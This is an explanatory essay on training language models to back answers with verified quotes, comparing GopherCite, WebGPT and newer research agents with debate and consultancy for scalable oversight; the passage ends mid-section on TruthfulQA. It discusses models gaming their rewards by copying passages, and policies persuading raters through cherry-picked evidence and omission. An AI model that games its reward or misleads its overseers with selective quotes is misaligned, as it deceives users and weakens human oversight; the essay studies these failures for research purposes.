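# Training AI models to support answers with quotes, viewed as a debate without an opponent

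## How models are trained to quote their evidence, and how debate works

By default, a language model answers a factual question just as fluently when the answer is false as when it is true, so the reader has to trust the answer or check it. Since 2021, developers have trained models to make checking easier by including short passages, copied word for word from a web page or other document, that are meant to support the answer. A program can confirm that the passages are copied exactly. During training, people or, in more recent systems, another model judge whether they support the answer.

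Debate is a different proposal for roughly the same problem, how to supervise a model that has read more than its supervisor. Two models argue in front of a judge, and each earns reward only for winning. A model that quotes evidence for its own answer looks rather like a debater without an opponent, though how close the resemblance is depends on the details of both procedures.

The first quoting systems learned from human preferences. In this method people called raters look at two outputs for the same question and say which is better. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those verdicts. It gives every output $y$ a score $r(y)$, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

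$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

so that a lead of one point means a chance of about 73%. The reward model can score far more outputs than raters could ever read. Reinforcement learning uses those scores to adjust the original model, now called the policy, so that it produces higher-scoring outputs. A penalty usually keeps the policy close to its starting point, since a policy under enough pressure will find outputs that score well and that no rater would like.

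### GopherCite

DeepMind's GopherCite is the clearest early example of a model trained to quote its evidence. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) built it from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and described it in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*.

The system first sends the user's question to Google unchanged, so the policy does not choose the search query. It then takes up to ten of the pages Google returns and trims them to fit what the model can read at once, about 4,000 tokens (fragments of words).

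It then writes a single string with three slots: an answer, the title of a document, and a quotation from that document. The answer comes first. Because the model writes from left to right, the probability of the whole string splits into

$$P(\text{answer}, \text{quote} \mid q, c) = P(\text{answer} \mid q, c)\; P(\text{quote} \mid \text{answer}, q, c)$$

where $q$ is the question and $c$ the retrieved text. The quote is therefore a passage chosen to go with an answer already on the page. One should not read too much into this, as the model has the documents in front of it before it writes either part. But Menick and colleagues are explicit that nothing in their method makes the quote the model's actual reason for the answer. Training rewards only the fit between the two.

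While the model fills the quotation slot, software can restrict it to text that occurs in the source. Reinforcement learning also penalizes any output with a misquotation, a wrong title or an empty slot. Even without the restriction, the model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time after a short round of supervised training.

Raters then see a question and two candidate answers, each with its quote and the title of the page it comes from. Their instructions tell them to mark an answer "plausible" if it would be a reasonable reply in conversation, and "supported" if the quote is "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". They then choose the answer they prefer. An answer with both marks should beat one that lacks a mark. Beyond that, raters have some freedom, and the instructions suggest favouring answers that are helpful, fluent and quick to read, for instance because the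 evidence is shorter.

The instructions also restrict what raters can use to judge an answer. Raters are told that the answers come from an untrustworthy model, but they may not use outside tools such as a search engine, and the interface hides the address of the page. They are asked to assume that Wikipedia, the source of the quotes in the instructions, is always correct. They can use outside knowledge only from memory, so an answer they happen to know is false does not count as supported. All the training data came from a pool that grew to 113 raters, who were admitted because they agreed with the researchers' verdicts on at least 85% of test examples.

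The team needed example answers in the three-slot format, but no good collection existed. So they showed Gopher a few examples, had it generate tens of thousands of candidates, asked raters to pick the good ones, and trained the model on about 5,000 of those. In each later round, the best current model produced new answers for rating. The team ran this loop four times with short factual questions and twice more with questions that call for an explanation.

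The final reward model, a smaller network of 7 billion parameters, learned from 33,242 pairs of answers. More than half of them (17,954) concern Natural Questions, a dataset of Google queries, and 5,338 concern ELI5, a dataset from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Another 5,817 pairs came not from raters but from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset whose claims carry labels such as "supported" and "refuted", which the researchers converted into pairs. Some of these pairs set "yes" against "no" with the same quote attached to both. Others give the same answer twice, once with its proper quote and once with random sentences. Such pairs teach a reward model to notice a quote that contradicts the answer or is irrelevant to it, but not an accurate, relevant quote that is incomplete.

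The reward model would have trouble learning that lesson in any case, because its input is only the question, the answer and the chosen quote, without the documents from which the policy took the quote. Menick and colleagues chose this deliberately, so that the reward model would work from the same material as a human user. The score is therefore a function $r(q, a, e)$ of question, answer and evidence. If two pages have the same title and share a sentence, an answer that quotes the sentence gets the same score for either page, even if the next line confirms the sentence on one page and retracts it on the other.

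DeepMind used the reward model in two ways. In reranking, the policy writes multiple candidate answers, working through the retrieved pages in turn, and the system shows the user the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, DeepMind used the scores to train the policy itself, over 520 steps. The two methods can also be combined.

The main measure is the share of questions for which most raters found the answer both plausible and supported. On a filtered set of 115 questions from Natural Questions, GopherCite reached 80% with the supervised model and the best of 64 candidates. Human annotators' reference answers and passages scored 83.5%, and a strong earlier question-answering system scored 58%. On 121 filtered ELI5 questions, the best version reached 67% with reinforcement learning and a choice among 16 candidates.

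| Version, with pages from Google | Natural Questions (filtered) | ELI5 (filtered) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| After reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised model, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| After reinforcement learning, best of 64 (Natural Questions) or 16 (ELI5) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

The whole difference between the first row and the best figure in each column comes from optimising against the reward model, which never receives the documents. Reinforcement learning seems to lower the score on Natural Questions when combined with reranking, but there are so few questions that the margins of error (six to seven points either way) overlap. Menick and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning narrows the range of answers the policy produces, which leaves reranking less to choose from. Their training mix was also weighted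 four to one towards ELI5.

The system can also use the reward model to decline questions, replying "I don't know" whenever the best score falls below a threshold. When the threshold is set so that the system attempts about 70% of the questions, the rates rise above 90% and 80%.

These results are good for 2022, with two qualifications. The ELI5 questions all had a top Reddit answer that contained a link, which probably makes them easier than average to support with a source. The figures also measure whether raters found an answer convincing given one quote, not whether it was true, and the same system's results on a benchmark of common misconceptions showed that the two can differ.

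### WebGPT

OpenAI had described a similar system a few months earlier in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which trained versions of GPT-3, the largest with 175 billion parameters, to use a text-only web browser. The model issues commands to search, follow links, scroll, find a phrase on the page or quote a passage. Every quotation goes onto a list of references. When the model stops browsing, or runs out of actions or room for references, it receives the question and the list and writes an answer of about a paragraph.

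This order is the reverse of GopherCite's, because the model collects quotes first and then writes the answer. The reversal isn't reassuring, since the same policy does both and is trained on a single reward given at the end. The policy also controls more of the evidence than GopherCite did, because it writes the search queries as well as choosing the passages.

People used the same browser to answer about 6,000 questions, nearly all from ELI5, and the policy learned by imitating them. Labellers also compared about 21,500 pairs of model answers. Around 16,000 of these comparisons were used to train the reward model and the rest for evaluation. The labelling was more demanding than GopherCite's. Labellers could rate how trustworthy each reference was and mark how well each claim was supported, and a comparison took about ten minutes. Yet training used only the final verdict on which answer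 was better. Nakano and colleagues did not require labellers to do any research, because they thought this would be difficult and subjective. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Even so, two labellers agreed only 73% of the time.

The best WebGPT model was trained by imitation, without reinforcement learning, and each of its answers was chosen from 64 candidates. Labellers preferred these answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. When the references were removed, a new group of contractors preferred them to the top Reddit answer 69% of the time. These percentages can't be compared with GopherCite's, because they measure preference between two answers rather than how often a quote supports a claim. The two projects structure the reward in the same way, and both teams acknowledged that this leaves room for cherry-picked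 evidence.

### Citation rewards in current research agents

Both systems are now outdated. Models that search and cite sources are common products, and in the training recipes published in 2025 and 2026, a language model does most of the grading that human raters used to do.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, give one such recipe in full. DR Tulu is an open research agent, a model that plans its own searches of the web and of scientific papers and then writes a long report with snippets of source text attached to its claims. To compute the citation reward, the training code first splits the report into claims. For each claim $c$ a grading model then answers two questions. One is whether the cited snippets support the claim, which gives a recall $r(c)$ of 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. The other is whether the snippets are relevant to it, which gives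 a precision $p(c)$ of 1 or 0. A claim without a citation loses its marks only if the grading model decides that it needed one. The score for the claim is

$$f(c) = \frac{2\,r(c)\,p(c)}{r(c)+p(c)}$$

and the reward for the whole report is $0.6\,\bar f + 0.4\,R_{\text{fmt}}$. Here $\bar f$ is the average of $f(c)$ over all claims, and $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is the share of citations that point to a snippet in the agent's store. A report in which every citation is valid and relevant, half the claims have full support and the other half partial support would earn 0.9.

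The first term in this formula corresponds to the rater's mark for "supported" in GopherCite, and the second to its mechanical test that the quote exists. A source that the agent retrieved but did not cite affects neither check.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) combines its two terms with the same weights. To score a cited claim, the grading model receives the user's question, one statement and the cited snippet, and judges whether the snippet supports the statement. It sees as little context as GopherCite's reward model did four years earlier.

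The main part of DR Tulu's training signal comes from rubrics, which are grading criteria specific to each question, rather than from the citation reward. A language model writes the first rubrics after a web search on the question. It adds more during training, when it can compare several of the agent's attempts at the question and the material each one retrieved. A rubric can therefore require a fact that one report left out and another attempt found. This provides a check on omission, and neither GopherCite nor WebGPT had anything like it. The check is fairly weak, because the model that writes the rubrics gets no reward for finding what is missing, and its instructions for negative criteria are to focus on active mistakes over missing features.

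Shao and colleagues branched a training run into two versions, one with the citation reward and one without. The two performed about equally well, which suggests that the rubrics produced most of the improvement. The researchers still list selective citation among the harms such agents could amplify.

*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) trains agents on synthetic puzzles whose answers depend on a chain of facts about unnamed entities. To earn full reward, an agent must identify the entities, cite web pages that support each fact, and connect the facts into a chain that reaches the final answer. A supported claim outside the chain earns little reward. But the method requires knowing how each question was constructed, which nobody knows for the questions people actually ask.

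Automatic grading can also reward copying. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied a common reward, the share of an answer's sentences that a checking model finds supported by the retrieved passages. The checker here sees all the passages, not just the ones the policy picked, but a sentence copied from them is still almost certain to pass, while one in the model's own words may not. When the team trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B on this reward, the reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9 and the share of copied text from 38.8% to 72.8%. The average answer fell from 74 words to 14, and the score for containing the correct answer fell from 45.5 to 27.6.

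The usual remedies made the model refuse more questions. A penalty for drifting from the original model kept copying at its old level but more than doubled refusals. With a penalty on copying, the model declined 64.5% of the questions. The team's own remedy scores each sentence separately and gives credit only if the model wrote the sentence itself, it adds something to the question, and the passages support it. In the median case, this reduced the error rate of such sentences by 38% and raised the number of supported ones by 46%. DR Tulu deals with copying more loosely, through negative rubrics that can penalise it when it appears.

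The shrinking answers are more relevant here than the copying. A reward that counts only whether each statement has support gives the model no incentive to include a statement that complicates the answer, and some incentive to omit it.

Going back to human graders might not help. *Search Arena* (2026) collected about 12,000 human votes comparing answers from models that use search, and found that both the number of citations and the type of source influenced which answer people preferred.

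### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train models on questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. All three were then at OpenAI, and Irving later worked on GopherCite. The basic game has five rules.

1. Both players receive a question.
2. Each player states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The players take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
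4. The judge, a human, reads the whole exchange and decides which player wins.
5. The game is zero-sum: one player's win is the other's loss, and each player maximises its own probability of winning.

The judge needs an instruction for choosing the winner, and Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Debate is a training method, so once training is over, the model can give its answer without debating.

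Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One player says Alaska and the other says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it until the first player points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second player replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one player has no argument left that it expects to change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge hears only the line of argument that the players believe will decide the question, not a full list of each place's merits. If the first player abandons Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, that player should lose, because Bali has turned out to be a sufficient answer to Alaska. A debate follows a single path through the possible arguments, so it can be short even when the complete case would be enormous. Irving and colleagues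 make this idea precise with an analogy to complexity theory.

This differs from a school debate or a trial in two ways. Nobody assigns a player the false side, and both players may give the same answer if both think it will win, so the game is not designed to train a liar. A player also needs to demonstrate only one flaw, even if the other side offered several arguments. This rule is awkward for arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence, so Irving and colleagues suggest that players state how confident they are in each point. A weak point is then open to attack only if the player who made it overstated it.

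When a question concerns material too large for the judge to read, such as a very large image or the whole internet, the players in a debate may reveal small pieces of it as they argue, such as part of a web page. Irving and colleagues set one condition: a revealed piece cannot itself be a lie. A quote that software has checked against its source meets this condition. Menick and colleagues intended their quoting method as a component that others could build into larger tasks, including debate.

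### Why honesty is supposed to win

The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They add that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

Debate rests on the idea that a lie has to fit with everything else the judge might learn, so each lie gives the honest player more chances to expose it. In an informal version of the game, two people argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. If the honest player says that a small spot is the cat's green eye, the liar cannot agree and says it is a blade of grass. But grass would also leave green above or below the spot, so the liar then has to explain why there is none.

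Irving and colleagues hope that three other claims follow from the central one. The first is that in every Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own, both players try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can and look for details that the other has missed. The second is that ordinary training methods, with a model playing against copies of itself, can find approximate equilibria and stay near them. This could fail if players became honest, got out of practice at answering dishonest arguments, and then lost to the next dishonest player that training produced. The third is that a model trained this way would be about as capable as one trained without any such constraint.

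The central claim, that lies are easier to refute than to defend, implies that honest answers win when both sides play well. This is called the truth-favouring property. To see why it holds, take a game in which neither side has a built-in advantage, so that equilibrium play guarantees each player at least half the wins. Suppose that a strategy of answering truthfully and refuting the other side's lies wins more than half the time against any liar and at least half the time against honest players. Then anyone facing a player who sometimes lies can switch to this strategy and win more than half the games. That contradicts the guarantee, so a player who sometimes lies cannot be at equilibrium.

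That supposition holds only if a refutation exists, the honest player can find it, it fits into the remaining turns, and the judge recognises it. The property also doesn't cover weak players, and a model plays very badly early in training.

Irving and colleagues ran one small test, on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that received only a few pixels. Two players, one assigned to be honest and the other to lie, saw the whole picture, named the digit they were arguing for, and took turns revealing one pixel each. They could choose which pixels to show but could not misreport them. With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. With six pixels from a debate, the honest player won 88.9% of the time, where a win meant that none of the nine false digits could beat the true one. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and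 85.2%. Much of the gain depended on making the liar commit to one false digit in advance. Without that commitment, the honest player's rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

A pixel in this game is much like a verified quote, because it is certain to be genuine and a player with something to gain chose it. The experiment is therefore modest but direct evidence that honest selection can beat dishonest selection when the two compete. It involved no language or human judge, and the players were search algorithms that could consult the judge at every move. The baseline was a few random pixels, so the experiment doesn't show how well the same judge would do if a single unopposed player had chosen them all.

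## Why the training resembles one side of a debate

Suppose a model can search a collection of documents that includes four trials of a herbal cold remedy. A small early trial found that the remedy shortens colds, but three larger ones found no effect. A user asks whether the remedy works. The model says it does and quotes the early trial word for word. A rater who reads only the answer and the quote will probably mark the answer as supported.

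The argument that this kind of training amounts to one side of a debate has four premises.

1. The policy chooses both the answer and the quotes that support it.
2. The rater judges the answer from those quotes, without the rest of the corpus.
3. The more convincing the rater finds the answer and its quotes, the more reward the policy earns.
4. Nobody earns anything by replying, for instance by finding the three larger trials.

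The policy therefore loses reward for leaving out the larger trials only if the rater notices the omission without help. So training favours a selective case on questions where it convinces raters better than a fair one.

Most parts of this procedure have a counterpart in the debate game. The answer corresponds to a debater's opening statement, and the quote to the evidence the debater reveals from material too long for the judge to read. The rater is the judge, although a reward model does most of the judging once training is under way. The reward for a convincing answer corresponds to the reward for winning. The procedure lacks only the next turn, when an opponent with something to gain would read out the larger trials.

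The premises hold better for some systems than for others. WebGPT's policy wrote its own search queries, so it could avoid the larger trials. GopherCite's policy quoted from pages that Google returned for the user's question, so it had less choice of evidence, although ten pages could easily cover all four trials. DR Tulu, the 2025 research agent, is a partial exception to the claim that omissions go unpenalized, because its grading criteria can include a fact found in another attempt at the same question.

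The premise about persuasion is the least exact. Raters also reward fluent and helpful answers, and under GopherCite's instructions, they were to reject an answer they knew to be false. A rater who remembered the larger trials would presumably reject the answer. Persuasion matters most on questions where raters know little, but those are the questions quotes are supposed to help with.

Even if all four premises are true, the argument shows only that when a selective case convinces raters better, nobody in the procedure has a reason to object. It doesn't show that the policy will mislead anyone. For example, a quote reporting that three large trials found no effect is probably more convincing than a quote from one small trial, and a policy that learns this will give the true answer without any opponent.

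### Where the comparison comes from

Nakano and colleagues made most of this argument about their own system, WebGPT. They wrote that their procedure rewards a model for cherry-picking sources that labellers will probably believe, whether or not those sources give a fair picture of the evidence. They expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and with harder or more subjective questions. They pointed out, as an early sign, that WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions in a question. This is weak evidence of cherry-picking, since a model that had only imitated people might do the same. They suggested debate as a possible remedy, describing it as training models to find evidence both for and against different claims.

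Menick and colleagues were more specific about what an opponent would do. Their example of cherry-picking is an answer that cites a study without mentioning that several others failed to replicate it. They suggested that a second agent could select evidence against the claim and use other quotes to show that the original one was misleading. When a model presents one side of a disputed question as settled, they thought such an agent could also help to some extent by pointing out the dispute.

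Menick and colleagues also noticed that some true answers are hard to support without an opponent. Their example is "No US President was ever an AI researcher". No short quote supports this claim, because a direct proof would have to list the occupations of every president. In a debate, the claim can still win if an opponent who would gain from a counterexample fails to produce one. In GopherCite, nobody is looking for a counterexample, so the lack of one gives the rater no evidence. The researchers did not think debate would solve every such case. For statistical claims, such as the share of Wikipedia articles about plants that contain the word "foam", they wanted a stronger procedure.

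One of GopherCite's errors has a similar cause. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page that mentions the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer as plausible and supported. A true answer would have been hard to support, because few people publish pages stating that Red Bull does not give you wings. When asked how much of the brain people use, the model could quote an article that debunked the ten-per-cent myth, and it answered correctly. Requiring a quote for every answer therefore favours claims that people have written down.

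Irving, who co-wrote both the debate proposal and the GopherCite paper, connected the two projects most directly in the interview *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022). He described a debate as a tree of arguments that ends in "leaves", which are facts a person can check. Facts that everybody already knows provide too few leaves for debates about interesting questions, and verified quotes add more. On this account, GopherCite was one part of a debate system that did not yet exist.

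The interviewer, Daniel Filan, worried that the training objective was "basically to confabulate convincing-sounding evidence". Irving replied that researchers would need interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, to find out whether a quote is the model's real reason for its answer. He treated whether a single quote is enough as a separate problem, which depends on the procedure around the model. His team had isolated the ability to give one quote and planned to add multiple quotes and adversarial replies later. The comparison with debate concerns that second problem, since a debater can win honestly with evidence that had no influence on its own opinion, provided that the evidence survives a reply.

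DeepMind's next published step did not add an opponent's replies. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot that again supplied the evidence shown to raters. DeepMind also changed the rating process by asking raters about each of the chatbot's rules separately.

Debate researchers made a similar comparison while measuring what an opponent adds, which required a version of debate without one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) used consultancy, in which a single model or person, the consultant, argues for one answer before a judge who may ask questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) dropped the judge's questions and described the result as a simplified version of the oversight in learning from human preferences.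 *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) called consultancy a worst case of such learning, where human feedback does not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, arranged the one-sided methods by how much help the judge gets. A judge who sees only the question and the proposed answer is closest to an ordinary reward model. A full consultancy adds speeches in defence of the answer. Quote-supported answering falls between the two, because the policy supplies a quote with its answer but gets no further turn to defend it.

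### Two answers side by side

One objection is that the policy does have an opponent, because GopherCite and WebGPT both learned from comparisons in which each answer competed with another. If one answer about the cold remedy quotes the small trial and the other quotes a larger one, a rater who reads both learns what the first answer left out, which the rater would miss by reading that answer alone.

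The two answers compete only weakly, because neither can respond to the other. If one omits the larger trials, the other may mention them, but only by chance. If both quote the small trial, the rater learns nothing from comparing them. That may happen often, since the answers come from closely related models. DeepMind took its pairs from the best models it had at each stage. OpenAI used WebGPT models of various sizes and training methods, but mostly the largest size. Menick and colleagues also suspected that reinforcement learning reduces the variety of a model's answers, which would make it rarer, as training goes on, for one answer to include what the other omits.

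The rating process further reduces the competition between the two answers. WebGPT's instructions told labellers to finish assessing the first answer before reading the second. Training used only the overall verdict from the labellers' assessments, and Nakano and colleagues merged "much better" with "better". A labeller might discover from the second answer that the first had hidden something decisive, but training would treat that verdict the same as a mild preference for the second answer.

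The reward model scores each answer separately, which removes most of what remains of the competition. Suppose the policy were rewarded for beating a rival answer $y'$. The chance that its answer $y$ wins would depend only on its lead, $r(y)-r(y')$, and $r(y)$ doesn't depend on $y'$. A stronger rival would therefore make the policy win less often, but the answer with the highest score would still be the best choice, whatever evidence the rival contained.

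In a debate, by contrast, the judge's opinion of an answer depends on the reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an answer quoting only the small trial scores 2 and one reporting all four trials scores 1. The selective answer then beats the fair one 73% of the time. If an opponent's reply citing the larger trials lowers the selective answer's score to −1, that answer wins only 12% of the time. A reward model that scores each answer separately cannot produce this reversal, whatever scores it assigns.

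Some of what raters learn from a pair does reach the reward model. If raters keep preferring answers that quote large trials to answers that quote small ones, the reward model can learn that small trials make poor evidence. That general rule would help with the cold remedy, but not where the selective quote looks as solid as the passage it leaves out, because the reward model then has no sign that anything is missing.

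Arnesen and colleagues tested a setup very similar to paired rating, called double consultancy, in which a judge chooses between two opposite answers after reading a one-sided case for each. The consultants never see each other's arguments. They learned to persuade a judge without an opponent, much as a quoting policy learns to score well without one. Comparing double consultancy with debate therefore gives an estimate of how much replies add. Showing the two cases together closed most of the accuracy gap between a single consultant and a debate. But judge accuracy rose as debaters improved and did not rise as consultants became more persuasive.

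Even double consultancy is probably too generous a comparison for paired rating, because Arnesen and colleagues made sure that the two cases defended opposite answers, whereas two answers from the same policy may well agree.

### The policy chooses what to argue for

A quoting policy also chooses its own answer, whereas in most consultancy experiments the researchers assign the answer, and half the time they assign the wrong one. This is still common. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, prompts the consultant to defend whichever of two opposing statements it receives and to persuade the judge. A quoting policy would argue that the cold remedy works only if it expected that answer to earn more reward than the alternative. Judges' accuracy with assigned consultants may therefore make one-sided training look worse than it is.

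In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed letting the consultant choose its answer and training it to be as convincing as possible. Roger called this almost the same as ordinary training from human preferences, except that an ordinary reward model usually scores answers on more than how convincing they are, and may have memorised some true answers during its own training.

Let $c_c$ be how convincing the best case for the correct answer is, and $c_i$ the same for the incorrect answer. If the consultant knows both values, it chooses the correct answer exactly when

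$$c_c > c_i$$

Training without an opponent works on questions where the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood, even if the model does not have truthfulness as a goal.

Roger also described a case in which free choice does better than a debate between assigned sides. The truth is slightly more convincing on average, but luck affects how convincing any particular argument is. $c_c$ comes from a normal distribution with mean $\epsilon$ and $c_i$ from one with mean $-\epsilon$, and both have a standard deviation $\sigma$ much larger than $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon = 0.1\sigma$, a judge who hears both sides and picks the more convincing one is right about 56% of the time. A consultant that cannot predict the luck does best by always arguing for the truth, so it always chooses the right answer.

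This depends heavily on the consultant being unable to predict which questions happen to favour the false answer. If it could, it would choose the false answer on those questions, and its choices would also be right only 56% of the time. Selective quotation is predictable in this way, because a policy that has read all four trials may be able to predict that the small one will convince a rater who never hears of the others.

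Akbir Khan, a debate researcher, objected to a different part of the model, Roger's assumption that an argument is equally convincing with and without an opposing argument next to it. Khan replied that one could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who heard only one of them might accept either. In a debate, the judge's confidence in the two sides has to add up to one, but this limit doesn't apply when a judge hears each argument alone. If Khan is right, there is little reason to expect $c_c > c_i$ on hard questions, and judges have to compare arguments to tell truth from falsehood. Roger agreed that interactions between arguments often matter, but thought that experiments would have to show which tasks they matter for.

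In a reply to Roger, one of the researchers behind the consultancy experiments defended random assignment as a way to measure supervision. If a model is right 90% of the time and chooses its own answers, a judge can reach 90% accuracy by agreeing with everything, so that score doesn't measure how well the supervision works. The researcher added that debate can also allow free choice, because a model rewarded for winning debates can learn to choose the answer it expects to defend successfully. Roger agreed.

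Kenton and colleagues tried both open versions and warn that using a weak judge to train a consultant that chooses its own answer may amplify the consultant's mistakes. But they only prompted their models, so, as Roger noted in a comment on the study, it remains unclear whether a model trained to be convincing would do best by arguing for what it believes.

### One question under four arrangements

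Quote-supported answering, consultancy, critique and debate differ in who may do what, and in what each participant gains from doing it.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the answer | Who may search | Who may reply | Who earns reward, and for what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote-supported answering | The policy | The policy | Nobody | The policy, for an answer that raters prefer |
| Consultancy | Usually the researchers; the consultant in the open version | The consultant | The judge, with questions | The consultant, for persuading the judge |
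| Critique | The answering model | The answering model, and the critic if the design allows it | The critic | The answering model, for acceptance; the critic, for pointing out flaws |
| Debate | Each debater in the original rules; the researchers in most experiments | Both debaters | Both debaters | Each debater, for winning |

In quote-supported answering, the policy answers that the cold remedy works, quotes the small trial, and receives its score. The rater can take the larger trials into account only if the answer mentions them or the rater already knows about them.

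A consultant arguing for the same answer would quote the same trial, but the judge could then ask whether anyone has repeated it. An evasive reply might give the consultant away, which is a risk a quoting policy doesn't face. The original debate rules kept the judge silent until the end, and Irving came to think this was a mistake because people need to ask clarifying questions and say what they currently believe. But the judge has to think of the right question, and the consultant still chooses what evidence to give in reply.

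With a critic, the judge no longer has to think of the question. The critic reads the answer and reports that three larger trials found no effect. It doesn't have to claim that the remedy is useless, and it has no answer of its own to defend. It does need access to the larger trials. A critic that sees only the answer and the quote can object that one small trial proves little, but it can't say what the other trials found.

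Rewarding a critic only for finding fault encourages it to invent faults in good answers. Elasky and colleagues avoid this by letting the critic agree or disagree with the answer, and both models can win. They call their format proposer-critic debate, although the critic never defends a competing answer. In their experiments, a single critique with no further exchange gave most of the benefit. Irving's use of "debate" also covers this, since he said in the interview that debate in the most general sense is the idea of models critiquing themselves.

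An opposing debater has to defend an answer of its own. It says that the remedy does not work and quotes the larger trials. If the first debater falsely objects that those trials used a lower dose, the opponent can quote the doses. Both debaters take a risk, because only one answer can win. Under the original rules, the first debater could also have avoided the dispute by answering from the start that the remedy does not work. Most experiments rule this out by assigning the debaters opposite sides. In Kenton and colleagues' open debate, one debater argues for the answer it would have given unprompted, and the other has to argue for the opposite answer.

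None of this helps if the opponent never finds the larger trials. If two debaters have read only the small trial, they can argue at length about its design, and the judge will still believe it is the only one.

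## What a model can leave out while quoting accurately

An answer with a quote can go wrong in three ways. The model may have invented the quote. The quote may be genuine but fail to support the answer. Or it may be genuine and relevant, but convincing only because the model left something out.

Software can prevent invented quotes. GopherCite could fill its quotation slot only with text from the source. Nakano and colleagues describe a simpler check in WebGPT's browser. When the model issued the command to quote a passage, the browser searched the current page for it, ignoring capitalization and spacing, and added it to the references only if it was there.

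A genuine quote that doesn't support the answer gets past the software, but a rater can catch it, because the screen shows both the answer and the quote. Menick and colleagues give the example of a question about what day the pubs ran dry in a poem called "9-3". GopherCite replied "Saturday 17th March, 1977" and quoted a verse that contains no date. Raters marked the answer as plausible but not supported.

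Errors like this are still common. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) tested several state-of-the-art agents and found that they frequently write oversimplified statements or conclusions that the cited evidence doesn't adequately support. Automatic graders may let some of these through. Under the grading instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC*, a statement counts as fully supported if the snippet backs most of it, and as partially supported even if a small part contradicts the snippet. Stricter instructions or more careful raters would help, since the grader has everything needed to spot these errors.

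However carefully a rater studies an answer and a selective quote, they will notice the omission only if they already know the missing evidence. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests whether language models can judge research agents, includes "evidence omission" among the faults it plants in the agents' work. In one case, an agent was investigating whether a more stimulating environment reduces inflammation in mice, and its notes described a review and an experiment that had both found a reduction. The researchers deleted both findings, leaving only a remark that the first search had mostly turned up the ordinary effects of ageing. The edited passage reads naturally. A judge would have to go back to the sources the agent had collected to see that something is missing, and a rater who receives only an answer and a quote can't do that.

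### Ten studies and two quotes

A small calculation shows how much an omission can matter. Suppose ten studies have tested a supplement, and three came out positive while seven found nothing. A study comes out positive with probability 0.8 if the supplement works and 0.3 if it doesn't. Before reading anything, the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that it works.

By Bayes' rule, each positive study multiplies the odds that the supplement works by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67. Each null result multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. Now a policy answers that the supplement works and quotes two of the positive studies. For a reader who takes the quotes at face value, the odds become

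$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.3}\right)^2 \approx 7.1$$

which is a probability of about 88%. For a reader who sees all ten studies they are

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.3}\right)^3\left(\frac{0.2}{0.7}\right)^7 \approx 0.003$$

which is a probability of about 0.3%.

The trusting reader's error is to treat the policy's choice of studies as a random draw. A belief of 88% would be correct if these were the only two studies, or if someone had picked them without looking at the results. But two studies picked at random from these ten would both be positive only one time in fifteen, and a reader who allowed for selection would be less convinced. Even if the supplement were useless, ten studies of it would include at least two positive ones 85% of the time, so the policy would usually have two to quote.

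A policy trained purely to convince people would still correctly say that this supplement doesn't work, because with these numbers a null result is stronger evidence than a positive one. A trusting reader who sees two null results becomes 92% sure that the supplement doesn't work, which makes the true answer slightly more convincing than the false one.

But ten studies of a supplement that works will include at least two null results 62% of the time, and the policy would wrongly call those supplements useless. If half of all supplements work, the policy would be right about 69% of the time, while someone who read all ten studies and chose the likelier answer would be right about 96% of the time.

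The answer a policy like this gives depends on which kind of study makes the better quote, not on any preference for false answers. Which kind that is can change for reasons unrelated to the supplement. If raters even slightly preferred good news, the policy would switch to recommending 85% of the useless supplements. Whether real training leads to selective quotation therefore depends on what raters actually find convincing, which can't be calculated.

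### What GopherCite's score on misconceptions measures

People sometimes take GopherCite's results on TruthfulQA as evidence of cherry-picking. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception. Menick and colleagues evaluated one set of GopherCite's answers in two ways. In the first, raters saw each answer with its quote and judged it as they had during training. In the second, they saw the answer without the quote, next to the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether it was literally true and whether it was informative.

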